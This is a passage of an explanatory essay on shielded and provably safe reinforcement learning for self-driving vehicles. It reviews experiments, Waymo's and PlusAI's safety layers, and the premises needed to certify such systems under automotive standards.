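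Such limits matter because full braking is a poor fallback if it throws passengers to the floor. If a bus could brake no harder than the European limit of 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing passengers, even in an emergency, its following distance at 20 m/s would rise from 22 to 77 metres, with the other values unchanged. Cano and colleagues' method can calculate such consequences automatically, but only after engineers have divided the road into a finite number of positions.

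## Experiments and vehicles in service

A driving system may have a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a shield or a proof of safety. These are three separate things, though accounts of the field often treat them as one. Training a network by reinforcement learning does not establish that its behaviour is safe. A shield can guard a policy trained in some other way, and its check may be only a rule of thumb. A proof also requires an exact specification, a conformant model and a fallback that is always ready. Most of the evidence for provably safe driving comes from short simulated trips. Waymo's robotaxis combine reinforcement learning with a check that outsiders cannot examine.

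### Provably safe policies in recorded traffic

The most direct test comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) tested policies on drone recordings of German motorway traffic. In each clip of about 12.5 seconds, the policy's car replaced one vehicle and had to reach where the human driver had ended up. The policy chose between manoeuvres such as keeping or changing lanes. The shield calculated everywhere the surrounding vehicles could go and removed from the policy's options every manoeuvre that might lead to a collision.

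Another experiment used CommonRoad-RL, the Munich group's software for training policies on recorded traffic, with recordings from three junctions in Aachen. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy could choose from 63 combinations of route, acceleration and lane. In both experiments, the baseline was a policy trained without the safety check. The table gives the results on clips not used in training.

| Test | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Goal reached without shield | Goal reached with shield |
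|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Motorway, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Aachen, Bendplatz | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Aachen, Frankenburg | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| Aachen, Heckstraße | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |

The shielded policies caused no collisions in training either, but they reached their goals less often. On the motorway their average speed was almost the same as the human drivers', so they were not simply driving slowly. The drop in goals reached was much larger at the junctions. The shield there has one check for the lane and another for the junction, and Krasowski also tested each separately. With only the lane check, the policy reached its goal more often than the baseline at two of the three junctions, but with only the junction check it did so less often at all three.

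The junction check keeps the car out of a junction whenever another vehicle could get there in time, and ignores traffic lights and right of way. At a fourth, more complex junction, the shielded car mostly stopped, so Krasowski left that junction out of the study. Adding traffic rules to the specification would probably recover some of the lost progress, because the shield could then disregard many moves by other drivers that are physically possible but illegal. The guarantee would then depend on those drivers obeying the rules.

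The test sets contained about 1,450 junction scenes. By the rule of three, no collisions in that many scenes would only show that the collision rate is below about 0.2 per cent. The proof supports a much stronger claim if its premises hold, and Krasowski set up the experiment so that they did. The program knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing was hidden from view. Krasowski removed pedestrians and cyclists, along with scenes in which the car started in an unsafe state or another vehicle suddenly appeared close to it at the start. The results show that the program carries out the proof correctly and how much this reduces the car's progress, but they are not evidence that the premises would hold on a street.

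Recorded vehicles also can't react to the policy's car. If it brakes where the human driver did not, the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and may drive into it. Krasowski reasonably excluded such collisions, since a real driver would often have braked. But the experiment can't show whether a cautious shield would cause rear-end collisions, or whether a driver would have made room for a merging car.

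Training behind the shield on the motorway took one million steps instead of three million. But each step took almost 50 times as long because the program had to check every possible manoeuvre, so training took 16 times as long overall. When Krasowski added the shield to policies that had trained without it, they caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 per cent of clips, as often as the best policy that had trained behind it. A developer who trains in simulation can therefore add the shield at the end, but a car that learns on a real road needs it during training.

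*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) examines how delayed information affects a shield. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the shield received another car's position late and had to prevent a collision however that car braked or accelerated. As the delay grew in half-second steps, the shield intervened earlier and for longer, and sometimes switched on and off repeatedly. In the earlier following-distance example, an extra half-second of delay raises the required gap from 22 to 36 metres. If engineers have allowed for the delay in the model, a slow sensor therefore leaves the car provably safe but can make it impractical.

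### Shields based on rules of thumb

Many shields in driving research have no proof of safety. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trained a policy to stay two seconds behind another car on a motorway. Their shield monitors the headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It starts braking when the headway falls to 1.6 seconds or the time to collision falls to 2.5 seconds, and brakes fully when the headway reaches 0.5 seconds or the time to collision reaches 1 second. If the policy is already braking harder, the shield leaves its command unchanged.

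Over 5,000 training trips of up to five minutes, the policy collided 30 times without the shield and never with it. An engineer can read and test the shield's rules more easily than a network. But the thresholds do not come from a proof, and they fail in some situations. The simulated roads had friction coefficients as low as 0.4. On such a road, a car doing 30 m/s needs about 115 metres to stop, yet the shield would begin braking for a stationary lorry only when it was 75 metres away. The experiment did not reveal this because the car in front never drove slower than 12 m/s.

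In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), an automated car tries to join a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that drive close together. Cars using policies trained without a penalty for risky manoeuvres collided fairly often in heavy traffic. A shield that allowed a lane change only if the time to collision was at least two seconds cut the collision rate to less than 0.1 per cent. The cars abandoned the manoeuvres that would otherwise have ended in collisions, so they did not join more platoons. By itself, this check would let a car change lanes two metres ahead of another vehicle travelling at the same speed, because the gap is not closing. Whether they then crash depends on what the simulated driver behind does next.

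A shield can come with a mathematical proof and still not be provably safe. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) proves that its shield makes learning safer and more efficient, and the shielded policy collided less than the baselines. In medium traffic it still had 2 collisions in 400 runs (0.5 per cent). In provably safe reinforcement learning, a single collision would show that a premise had failed or the program had a bug. The paper suggests reducing collisions by tuning the cost limits and the number of steps the shield predicts ahead, or by adding collision limits to the controller that carries out the manoeuvre.

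*PlanRL* (2026) tested a driving policy with and without an added safety rule on complete routes through CARLA's simulated towns. With the rule, the policy completed 93 per cent of its route distance, down from 99, but its score for avoiding infractions, where 100 is perfect, rose from 81 to 87. The benchmark's driving score, which combines the two, rose only from 80 to 81. An added rule was more clearly worthwhile for Roach, an older policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 59 to 68 per cent, while the share of its routes it completed fell from 96 to 95 per cent. Neither combination of policy and rule had a guarantee, and the better one succeeded on only 70 per cent of routes.

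### When the shield is switched off

Another useful measure is the shield's intervention rate, which *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines as the share of situations in which the policy proposes an action outside the safe set. A high rate means that the policy and shield are poorly matched. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it can also result from a lax shield or, even with a strict one, from a car that stays parked. Switching the shield off shows more directly what the policy has learned.

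When Krasowski tested policies on the motorway without the shield, those trained behind it collided in 23 and 27 per cent of clips, compared with about 1 per cent for those trained without it. The shield had always removed dangerous manoeuvres, so the policies trained behind it had never experienced their consequences. Kuutti and colleagues also tested their policies without the shield but found the opposite. Neither the policy trained behind the shield nor the one trained without it collided in ten hours of driving, but the first stayed at least 1.69 seconds behind the car in front, while the second came as close as 1.53 seconds. With a much smaller network, the policy trained without the shield crashed in all 120 test runs, and the one trained behind it crashed in none.

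Kuutti and colleagues also trained another network to provoke collisions by driving the car in front. Both larger policies kept a safe distance even then. The small network trained with the shield also avoided collisions, though it sometimes came close, while the small network trained without the shield kept crashing.

The difference probably arose because Kuutti and colleagues subtracted a little reward whenever the policy breached the shield's limits, so it learned to stay away from them. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports this explanation. Policies that had collided on an unfamiliar map were trained further on that map behind a shield based on control barrier functions, with a penalty for interventions. The shield changed 13.7 per cent of one policy's actions before this training and 6.1 per cent afterwards. The policy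 also became safe with the shield switched off. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policy had not become safe by stopping. However, each test lasted only eight simulated minutes.

A shield with a valid proof works whatever policy it is paired with, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. On a real road, a sensor may fail or another vehicle may do something the model excludes, and a policy that has learned to avoid risk could then prevent a crash. A masked policy that was never penalised for risk may not have learned to avoid it. Developers can reduce this weakness with little extra effort by letting the policy encounter dangerous situations in simulation, as Krasowski's unshielded policies did, and adding the shield before it drives a real car.

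### Scale instead of constraints

Researchers at Apple relied on an enormous amount of practice, without a shield or a limit on expected harm. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by *self-play*, in which the other road users are copies of the same policy and learn at the same time. They trained it on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in less than ten days, on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At their estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the training cost under $8,000.

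Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated town. Each agent received rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements, with weights that varied randomly between agents. Some therefore drove cautiously while others ran red lights, and none could observe which kind of driver another agent was. The training program discarded up to 80 per cent of the recorded steps because they offered little to learn from. The agents learned to merge from several blocked lanes into one and to turn round when a road was closed, though nobody had programmed these situations into the training. Many of the harder skills appeared only after 90 million kilometres or more of simulated driving.

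The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks without further training. It was trained without any human driving data, but two of the benchmarks use recordings of real traffic. In one of these two, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated driver had swerved into the car or the scene had begun with two road users already overlapping.

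In a long test among copies of itself, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents, while American drivers have one police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres. The comparison is skewed in the policy's favour. For this test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the agents make decisions more often and set every agent to put safety first, whereas human drivers share the road with others who may not.

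The recorded scenes give a worse figure. Each was shorter than 100 metres, so all 44,097 together cover less than 4,410 kilometres, and five avoidable collisions over that distance is at least one every 882 kilometres. This isn't a fair estimate for ordinary driving either, because the benchmark includes many merges, turns and encounters with pedestrians, and faulty sensor data or odd behaviour by simulated drivers contributed to the five collisions. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, which shows how strongly a simulated crash rate depends on the other road users in the simulation.

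*SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference between self-play policies and human drivers as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. A policy trained only with copies of itself might learn, for example, that others always brake when it edges into a gap. Randomising the agents' driving styles reduces this risk, but it can't ensure that any of those styles matches that of the driver behind at a real merge.

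Other self-play experiments have had much higher collision rates. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies among vehicles controlled by a simple car-following formula. A policy trained on 10 maps without human data had at-fault collisions in 42.8 per cent of tests. The rate was 3.2 per cent with 10,000 maps and 3.8 per cent with 50,000, so the improvement had levelled off. Half an hour of human driving data also helped when maps were few. With 100 maps, it reduced the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, although three hours of data reduced it only to 21.8 per cent.

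On present evidence, large-scale training produces far more capable drivers than the provably safe methods do. Apple's policy handled roundabouts, pedestrians and road closures, while Krasowski's shielded car usually failed to reach its goal at junctions, even without pedestrians. But Apple's policy has only a measured error rate, not a proof of safety, and that rate applies to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caution that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. A developer could put a shield in front of such a policy, and Krasowski's results suggest that adding one after training can work, but it is not yet known how much of its skill the policy would keep under a strict shield.

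### Trials on real vehicles

A policy that performs perfectly in simulation may fail on the road because real sensors are noisier, the vehicle responds slightly differently, and people behave differently from simulated ones. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) analysed 641 papers and found that developers usually limit learning to higher-level decisions, such as when to change lanes. Conventional planning methods then calculate the exact path and act as a safety layer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this division of labour in 2016. It gives engineers a component they can inspect, although they may not have proved it safe.

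*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) moved a policy from simulation to a full-size vehicle without retraining it. Twenty times a second, the policy chose a path curvature and a speed of up to 35 km/h, but in the first tests a safety layer limited the vehicle to 15 km/h. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 2 metres to stop from 15 km/h and about 8 metres from 35 km/h. The lower speed made the trial much less dangerous, but it also means the trial provides little evidence about how the policy would drive at normal town speeds. The safety layer was a shield in the sense that it changed commands, but a speed limit alone can't prevent a collision.

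In *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026), a small part of the learning took place on a real vehicle. A person first drove an unmanned ground vehicle past an obstacle 24 times, 12 times on each side, to provide examples. The policy then continued learning on the vehicle in two tasks, one with one of the two routes blocked and one that followed a figure of eight. It proposed a short path ten times a second. A shield combining control barrier functions with a predictive controller checked each proposal, and the controller then calculated the steering and speed commands. Afterwards, the researchers stopped the learning and tested the policy on a course it had not practised on, with corners and obstacles.

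A trial like this can show that the calculations run fast enough on board and that the shield works with real sensors and brakes. But an obstacle course does not test the assumptions about other drivers that a guarantee in traffic depends on.

### Waymo's driver and its validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case in regular service, although the company describes them in blog posts with few technical details. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes three systems built on one large model: the Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator produces traffic and sensor data, and the Critic judges how well the Driver did. Each has a large version and a smaller one trained to imitate it, because the large Driver would not fit on a car's computer.

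The Driver learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it practises by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic searches recordings from the driverless fleet for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. Waymo then tests the changes in simulation and releases the new version only after its safety review, so the Driver does not learn by trial and error with passengers on board.

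With a trained Critic, engineers don't have to write a formula for every aspect of good driving, a task at which many hand-written reward functions failed. Waymo says that without a good Critic the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". However, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they could share its flaws. If that model represents people in wheelchairs badly, the Simulator may seldom produce them, and the Critic may not detect when the Driver passes one too closely. Waymo's road data and human reviewers offer some protection, since they do not depend entirely on the model.

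Waymo puts what it calls a validation layer between the Driver and the wheels to check every path the Driver proposes. The August 2026 post calls the layer a "hard backstop" that intervenes if a path would break a limit or risk a collision, so it functions as a shield. The ability to make such checks is also Waymo's main argument against pure end-to-end systems. Waymo's model passes rich internal signals from part to part, as an end-to-end network does, but it also outputs explicit objects and road layouts that another component can check.

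The same post describes the layer as "AI-based". It checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This could describe at least two designs. In one, a trained network might predict where a pedestrian could be in two seconds, and a fixed formula would compare that area with the planned path. An assessor could verify the formula but would still need evidence that the prediction covers everything the pedestrian might do. In the other, a network might determine whether a path is acceptable. The assessor would then face the same difficulty as with the Driver, and retraining the layer could invalidate earlier evidence.

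*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned check, or shield, that estimates the probability that a whole manoeuvre will stay safe and makes risky manoeuvres less likely. In a simulated grid town, the shield reduced safety violations during training by 87 per cent compared with the same kind of policy without it, and by 83 per cent compared with a Lagrangian method. When the shield was trained beforehand, violations fell almost to zero. But the simulated sensors made no errors, the safety rules were assumed to be correct, and even then the method did not guarantee that no violation would occur.

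A second learned system adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 cases and the validation layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If the failures are independent, one path in 10 million is dangerous and gets through. If both systems rely on the same faulty detection of a pedestrian, the layer may miss nearly every resulting dangerous path. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the December 2025 post, the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. The two therefore seem to share some information, and Waymo has not explained how much.

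The posts also omit the layer's exact specification, its assumptions about other road users, the fallback it uses when it rejects a path, its intervention rate, and whether it is active while the Driver trains. Without these details, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether any part of the check amounts to a proof, and the posts include no claim that it does. The available evidence therefore supports calling Waymo's system a policy trained partly by reinforcement learning and guarded by a shield, but not calling it provably safe reinforcement learning.

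Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is strong evidence that the complete system works well on the streets where it operates. It can't show how much of this is due to reinforcement learning, the validation layer, the sensors or the choice of streets, because all of them were present on every mile. Waymo could help separate their effects by publishing how often the validation layer rejected a path and what would probably have happened otherwise, which it could estimate by replaying the rejected paths in its Simulator.

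### PlusAI's trucks

PlusAI, an American developer of self-driving lorries, combines self-play with a separate check. According to its paper *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its system, SuperDrive, starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. PlusAI wants SuperDrive to drive better than humans, so it adds practice among simulated drivers that learned by self-play. To make dangerous encounters more common, the company gives these drivers conflicting aims, such as by telling 60 per cent of them to change lanes at the same time. PlusAI had to extend earlier self-play research from cars on local streets to heavy lorries on motorways, where a driver must plan for a merge or exit much further ahead.

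The company writes that "even the smartest learning system isn't a safety case on its own". The planner therefore generates several possible paths, and a layer called Guardrails rejects any that would cause a collision or violate other basic constraints. The lorry follows the best remaining path. This is masking applied to whole paths instead of single commands. It should interfere less than emergency braking if the planner's paths vary enough. If every path changes lanes into the same occupied gap, Guardrails will reject them all.

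PlusAI also says that the safety of SuperDrive's driving "is now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash rate or test results to support this. Like Waymo, PlusAI describes a learned policy with a shield. Its published description omits the model Guardrails uses to predict other vehicles and what the lorry does when no path passes its checks, both of which provably safe reinforcement learning requires.

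## From safe reinforcement learning to a certificate: the argument premise by premise

Suppose that a maker such as Waymo or PlusAI did publish a proof of the strict kind, with a shield that verifies every action against a conformant model. The argument that an authority should then certify the car's decisions has five premises:

1. The specification covers what an assessor must be assured of.
2. The model covers everything the car and other road users can do.
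3. The car knows its true state, meaning its own position and speed and those of everyone around it.
4. The shield's check is correct, finishes in time and always has a fallback.
5. An assessor can accept such a proof in place of some testing.

If the first four premises hold, the car never takes an action that could break the specification, whatever its neural network proposes. The assessor does not have to interpret the network or wait for 275 million miles of driving, and the proof still holds after retraining.

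A failure of premise 2, 3 or 4 will usually pass without a crash. But a collision that the specification forbids requires at least one such failure, so

rate of forbidden collisions ≤ *m* + *s* + *k*,

where *m* is how often the car or another road user does something outside the model, *s* is how often the car misjudges its state by more than the shield allows for, and *k* is how often the check itself fails. The maker therefore has to show that these failures are rare, as well as that the specification is the right one.

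### What the specification leaves out

The UN rules require freedom from unreasonable risk, which no formula fully defines. A car that is never to blame for a crash can still be dangerous to ride in, and a shield that checks only for collisions does not check much else that an assessor cares about. For example, it would let a car pass a stopped school bus whenever no child could reach the car's path in time to be hit, even where the law forbids this.

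A deeper gap is that the proof applies only while the car is in a state that meets the specification. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. A car in that situation already violates the specification, so the proof cannot establish whether it may pull over to the kerb.

Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, call this "specification uncertainty". They distinguish it from technical uncertainty (whether the system behaves safely in all conditions) and assurance uncertainty (whether the evidence justifies confidence). A proof reduces technical uncertainty but can't establish that the engineers chose the right formula.

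Defenders of the approach can reply that a written specification is easy to correct. If a car drives past a school bus, engineers can add a rule against it, and an assessor can read the rule and object to its wording. A badly chosen reward is much harder to spot because its effects appear only in the trained behaviour. But rules can conflict. If an ambulance is behind a car at a red light, one rule may require the car to clear the way and another may require it to stay behind the line. Since the car can't satisfy both, engineers must rank the rules, and they can no longer guarantee that the car will always obey the lower-ranked one.

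The premise is false for the vehicle as a whole and will probably remain so. It is defensible for a narrower claim, such as "the car never causes a collision with a road user it has detected", but other evidence must then support the rest of the safety case.

### A model between timid and too narrow

In the following-distance example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the model assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Under that assumption, the rear car may follow 22 metres behind. Some cars can brake at 10 m/s² on a dry road. If the front car brakes that hard, it stops after 20 metres, and the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h even though the rear car's shield worked perfectly.

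Engineers can raise the assumed limit to 10 m/s², which increases the required gap by five metres, to 27 metres. A cautious model adds a similar margin to every assumption. In dense traffic, other drivers move into the longer gap, and the car has to drop back again. Krasowski's shielded car reached its goal in fewer than a third of the junction scenes in Aachen because the model allowed for too many moves by others.

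Even researchers with an accurate laboratory set-up face this choice. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small quadrotor with a shield that looks several steps ahead. The shield's model needs an upper limit on the difference between the predicted and actual state. The largest difference they measured on the real drone was 0.127, but many of the readings were outliers, so they used the mean plus three standard deviations, or 0.052. This was sensible for a small drone in a laboratory, but their measurements included errors more than twice as large as the proof permits.

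The best reply is to test the model directly. *Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards* (Camus, 2019) describes how UnCoVerCPS, a European research project on verifying machines while they operate, did this. Engineers run the real system, often in situations chosen to be difficult, and check whether its behaviour stays within the model's predictions. A single recording outside those predictions refutes the model. Recordings within them can't prove it, however many there are, but they let the tester put a limit on how often it fails. If 3,000 recorded emergency stops include none harder than 8 m/s², the rule of three puts the share of harder ones below 0.1 per cent. Emergency stops are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can collect this evidence quickly.

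Dropping an assumption after a driver breaks it helps when a car strays into the oncoming lane some way ahead, but not when the front car brakes at 10 m/s². By the time the rear car detects the braking, a 22-metre gap is already too short.

The premise is credible for the car itself, because engineers can measure its brakes and steering thoroughly. It is never strictly true of other people in open traffic, and the maker in effect chooses how often it will fail. That choice is easier at low speed and with few kinds of road user, as in an automated car park.

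### When the sensors are wrong

Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second, which requires a gap of 22 metres. The true gap is 20.5 metres, but the sensors measure it as 22.5. The shield correctly calculates that 22.5 is more than 22 and approves the action.

If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before its next decision and needs another 36.75 metres to stop, for a total of 47 metres. It has only 20.5 + 25 = 45.5 metres, so it hits the front car at about 15 km/h. With the true gap, the shield would have limited the acceleration to about 1.2 m/s², and the car would have stopped just in time. Every step of the proof is valid, but it assumes a gap of 22.5 metres when the true gap is 20.5 metres.

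Engineers can account for the sensor error in the calculation. If the sensors never overstate the gap by more than 2 metres, the shield subtracts 2 metres from every reading. It treats a reading of 22.5 metres as 20.5 and blocks the action. The measured gap must now be at least 24 metres before the car may accelerate fully, or 29 metres if the sensors can also overstate the front car's speed by 2 m/s.

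The difficulty lies in the word "never". If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, a reading would be more than 2 metres too high about 3 times in 100,000, or roughly once an hour at ten independent readings a second. Nearly all these errors would be harmless, because the gap would be much larger than necessary or the front car would not brake. But the error rate alone only limits forbidden collisions to about one an hour. That limit is too high to be useful, since human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have a serious-injury crash only about once in 4.8 million miles, or 190,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. The assessor also needs to know how often such an error coincides with a short gap and hard braking, and the proof does not supply that figure.

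No margin helps if the sensors miss a pedestrian altogether. Camus left perception out of the assessment because the project had not worked on it, and called it "probably the weakest link in the control loop". To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, its maker would need three million encounters without a miss, and an independent way to check which pedestrians were there.

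A shield has the advantage of needing less information than the policy. To avoid collisions, it has to identify which parts of the road are certainly empty, and can treat everything else as occupied. Radar and lidar can often show which parts are empty without recognising any objects, in line with Salay and Czarnecki's proposal to detect all obstacles instead of all pedestrians. But a cloud of steam can look solid and make the car brake unnecessarily. The shield must also predict how obstacles will move, and an unidentified object beside the lane could be a dustbin or a child. If the shield assumes that every such object might run into the road, the car will have to drive very slowly on many streets.

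A monitor could also switch to the fallback in unfamiliar situations. Eilers and colleagues detect these by training several policies separately and comparing their choices, which tend to differ in situations the policies haven't been trained on enough. The policies may also disagree because two choices are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so the method subtracts the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. It worked in simple grid worlds, but it would not catch the 2-metre error, because a gap of 22.5 metres is familiar.

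This is the most doubtful of the first four premises. A shield makes clear exactly how accurate perception has to be, but perception remains almost as hard to certify as before.

### The check and its fallback

Even with the theorem proved, the program that runs the check in the car thousands of times an hour may contain a bug or round a number the wrong way. Camus would treat this program as part of the car's embedded software, so the maker would have to develop it as rigorously as the brake software. Existing standards suit the shield because it has explicit requirements, people can read its code, and a tester can calculate the right answer in advance. Tools used during development also need scrutiny. Camus put CORA, the Technical University of Munich's program for calculating reachable sets, in the class that requires the most thorough qualification.

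This advantage disappears if the shield is itself a trained network. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested two shields on a simulated robot car that had to avoid pillars and walls. Both used a fallback policy trained by reinforcement learning. The first shield used a network to estimate whether an action was safe, and the robot sometimes hit things during training. The second simulated the action and then the fallback, and approved the action only if the robot came safely to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. But the shield's model was the simulator in which the robot drove, so premises 2 and 3 held automatically. With the learned shield in *FAITH* (2026), the safety rate was 99.98 per cent in one environment and 100 per cent in another. That is impressive for a network, but a check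 that is supposed to be a proof cannot fail even 2 times in 10,000.

Camus lists uncertain worst-case running times among the weak points of the project's techniques. A check that normally takes 50 milliseconds may occasionally take much longer in a crowded scene. If it takes half a second, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before the check finishes.

The fallback largely solves this problem. If the check doesn't finish by the deadline, a timer starts the manoeuvre verified at the previous decision, so the car stays safe, but the ride gets worse. With two decisions a second and one late check in 100,000, the car would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 14 hours of driving, and the drivers behind would have to react each time. The timer and the brakes must also keep working when the main computer hangs, which requires duplicate hardware of a kind car engineers know how to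 build.

Stopping is a poor fallback in a motorway lane and a much worse one on a level crossing. Engineers can require every fallback to end in a suitable place, so that the car enters a crossing only if it could still clear the crossing after a fault. The shield must then check further ahead and reject more actions. A long bridge without a hard shoulder may have no suitable place to stop.

Provided that conventional code carries out the check, this premise is the easiest of the four to defend.

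### What an assessor could accept

Camus examined whether the UnCoVerCPS approach could be certified under ISO 26262 and the provisional version of what is now ISO 21448. Camus went through both documents clause by clause and rated the project's techniques as high potential, medium potential, neutral or problematic. The rating was neutral for most clauses of ISO 26262. Verification during driving was rated high potential for the clauses on measures that make the function safer and on the software's safety requirements and architecture. Camus thought it was mainly valuable for handling the endless variety of traffic, because the car checks the situation it is in and engineers do not have to foresee it. Camus also gave a rating of "problematic" for the same clauses, because immature techniques could endanger certification.

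Camus declined to give a general verdict, for four reasons. A certificate covers the whole car, including sensors and actuators that the project had not studied. The traditional standards assume complete, explicit requirements. The new standard was still provisional, and most of the techniques were far from mature. Only one of these obstacles has clearly gone, because the new standard was published as ISO 21448 in 2022. The study's reservations carry particular weight because it was one of the project's own reports, and its internal reviewers included Matthias Althoff, who helped develop the verification methods.

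Camus recommended a generalised form of the Simplex architecture to make certification possible. Online verification would go in the simple channel, which guards a complex channel that could use artificial intelligence.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) outlined a safety case for a system that keeps learning in use. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. They left open what evidence would support these claims. A shield could supply much of it. The invariant set describes the safe configurations, the check vets every action of the changed policy, and the verified fallback leads to a standstill. The top claim also depends on definitions of "acceptably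 safe" and of the environment, which a shield can't supply. These definitions correspond to premises 1 and 2.

Bragg and Habli also worried that restrictions on learning might stop a system from discovering the safest course of action. For example, a shield that can verify only braking will block a swerve even when swerving would avoid a crash more reliably. They suggested letting the system make its mistakes in simulation, but noted that simulated and real environments differ. The system could then learn to swerve in simulation, but the shield would still block the swerve on the road until engineers found a way to verify it.

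The most detailed procedure is AMLAS-RL, which Imrie and colleagues adapted from an existing method for networks trained on labelled data. It has six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned component.
2. Translate these into requirements that the developers of the policy can use.
3. Write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
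4. Design the reward, then train and test the policy.
5. Have a separate team verify it, using a plan that the developers have not seen.
6. Integrate the policy into the full system and record its errors.

Each stage adds a piece of argument and evidence to the safety case, and the team returns to an earlier stage after a failure. In the worked example, the simulated delivery vehicle passed 1,000 internal tests, reaching its goal on 60.2 per cent of missions and colliding on 7.6 per cent. The verification team then found that it spent too long in unsafe zones when it started close to the obstacle, so the process returned to stage 3.

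The same team also used a formal method. It estimated the probabilities for a simplified Markov model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials, then analysed the model with a program called PRISM. The results were 60.4 per cent success, 5.8 per cent collisions and 17.5 time steps in unsafe zones, which met all three requirements. Because the formal analysis described average missions, it missed the weakness that 250 well-chosen tests revealed.

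In the paper's model, state 2 stands for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal. The printed formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the swap is probably just an error in the write-up. But a computer given the printed formulas would approve a vehicle that crashed on most of its missions, so an assessor who accepts a proof still has to read the specification line by line.

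A proof would fit naturally at stage 5 of AMLAS-RL, but the example doesn't include one about individual actions. Imrie and colleagues mention a shield only as something the team might add if the vehicle misbehaved at stage 6. Their requirement of no more than one collision in ten missions is also far too lax for a road.

Aviation has a longer history of formal evidence, but it has not settled the matter either. In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) found no accepted way to certify reinforcement learning. The European aviation regulator's 2023 guidance covered only supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. Ribeiro and colleagues propose four levels, from D for minor consequences to A for catastrophic ones, each adding requirements to the one below. They would also treat a retrained policy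 used in a safety-critical area as a new policy that must be certified again. This would be a heavy burden for a robotaxi company that retrains often. A shield could reduce it by letting the assessor concentrate on whatever the specification leaves out.

The premise is reasonable if "some testing" means the right tests. In the invented robotaxi company's safety case, a proof could replace most of the two million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, those encounters only show that the collision rate is below 1.5 per million encounters like those in the simulator. The proof could not replace the tests of perception, brakes or fallback, and it would require new tests to measure how often its assumptions fail.

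### Toy problems and what came after

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020. They wrote that certification of controllers trained by reinforcement learning "usually is performed for toy problems or simple control tasks", such as running a stirred chemical tank or keeping a simulated car on a narrow road. They also considered it unrealistic in many real problems to assume that engineers know a set of safe states beforehand. Across the whole field, they found no clear certification process and hardly any detailed case studies.

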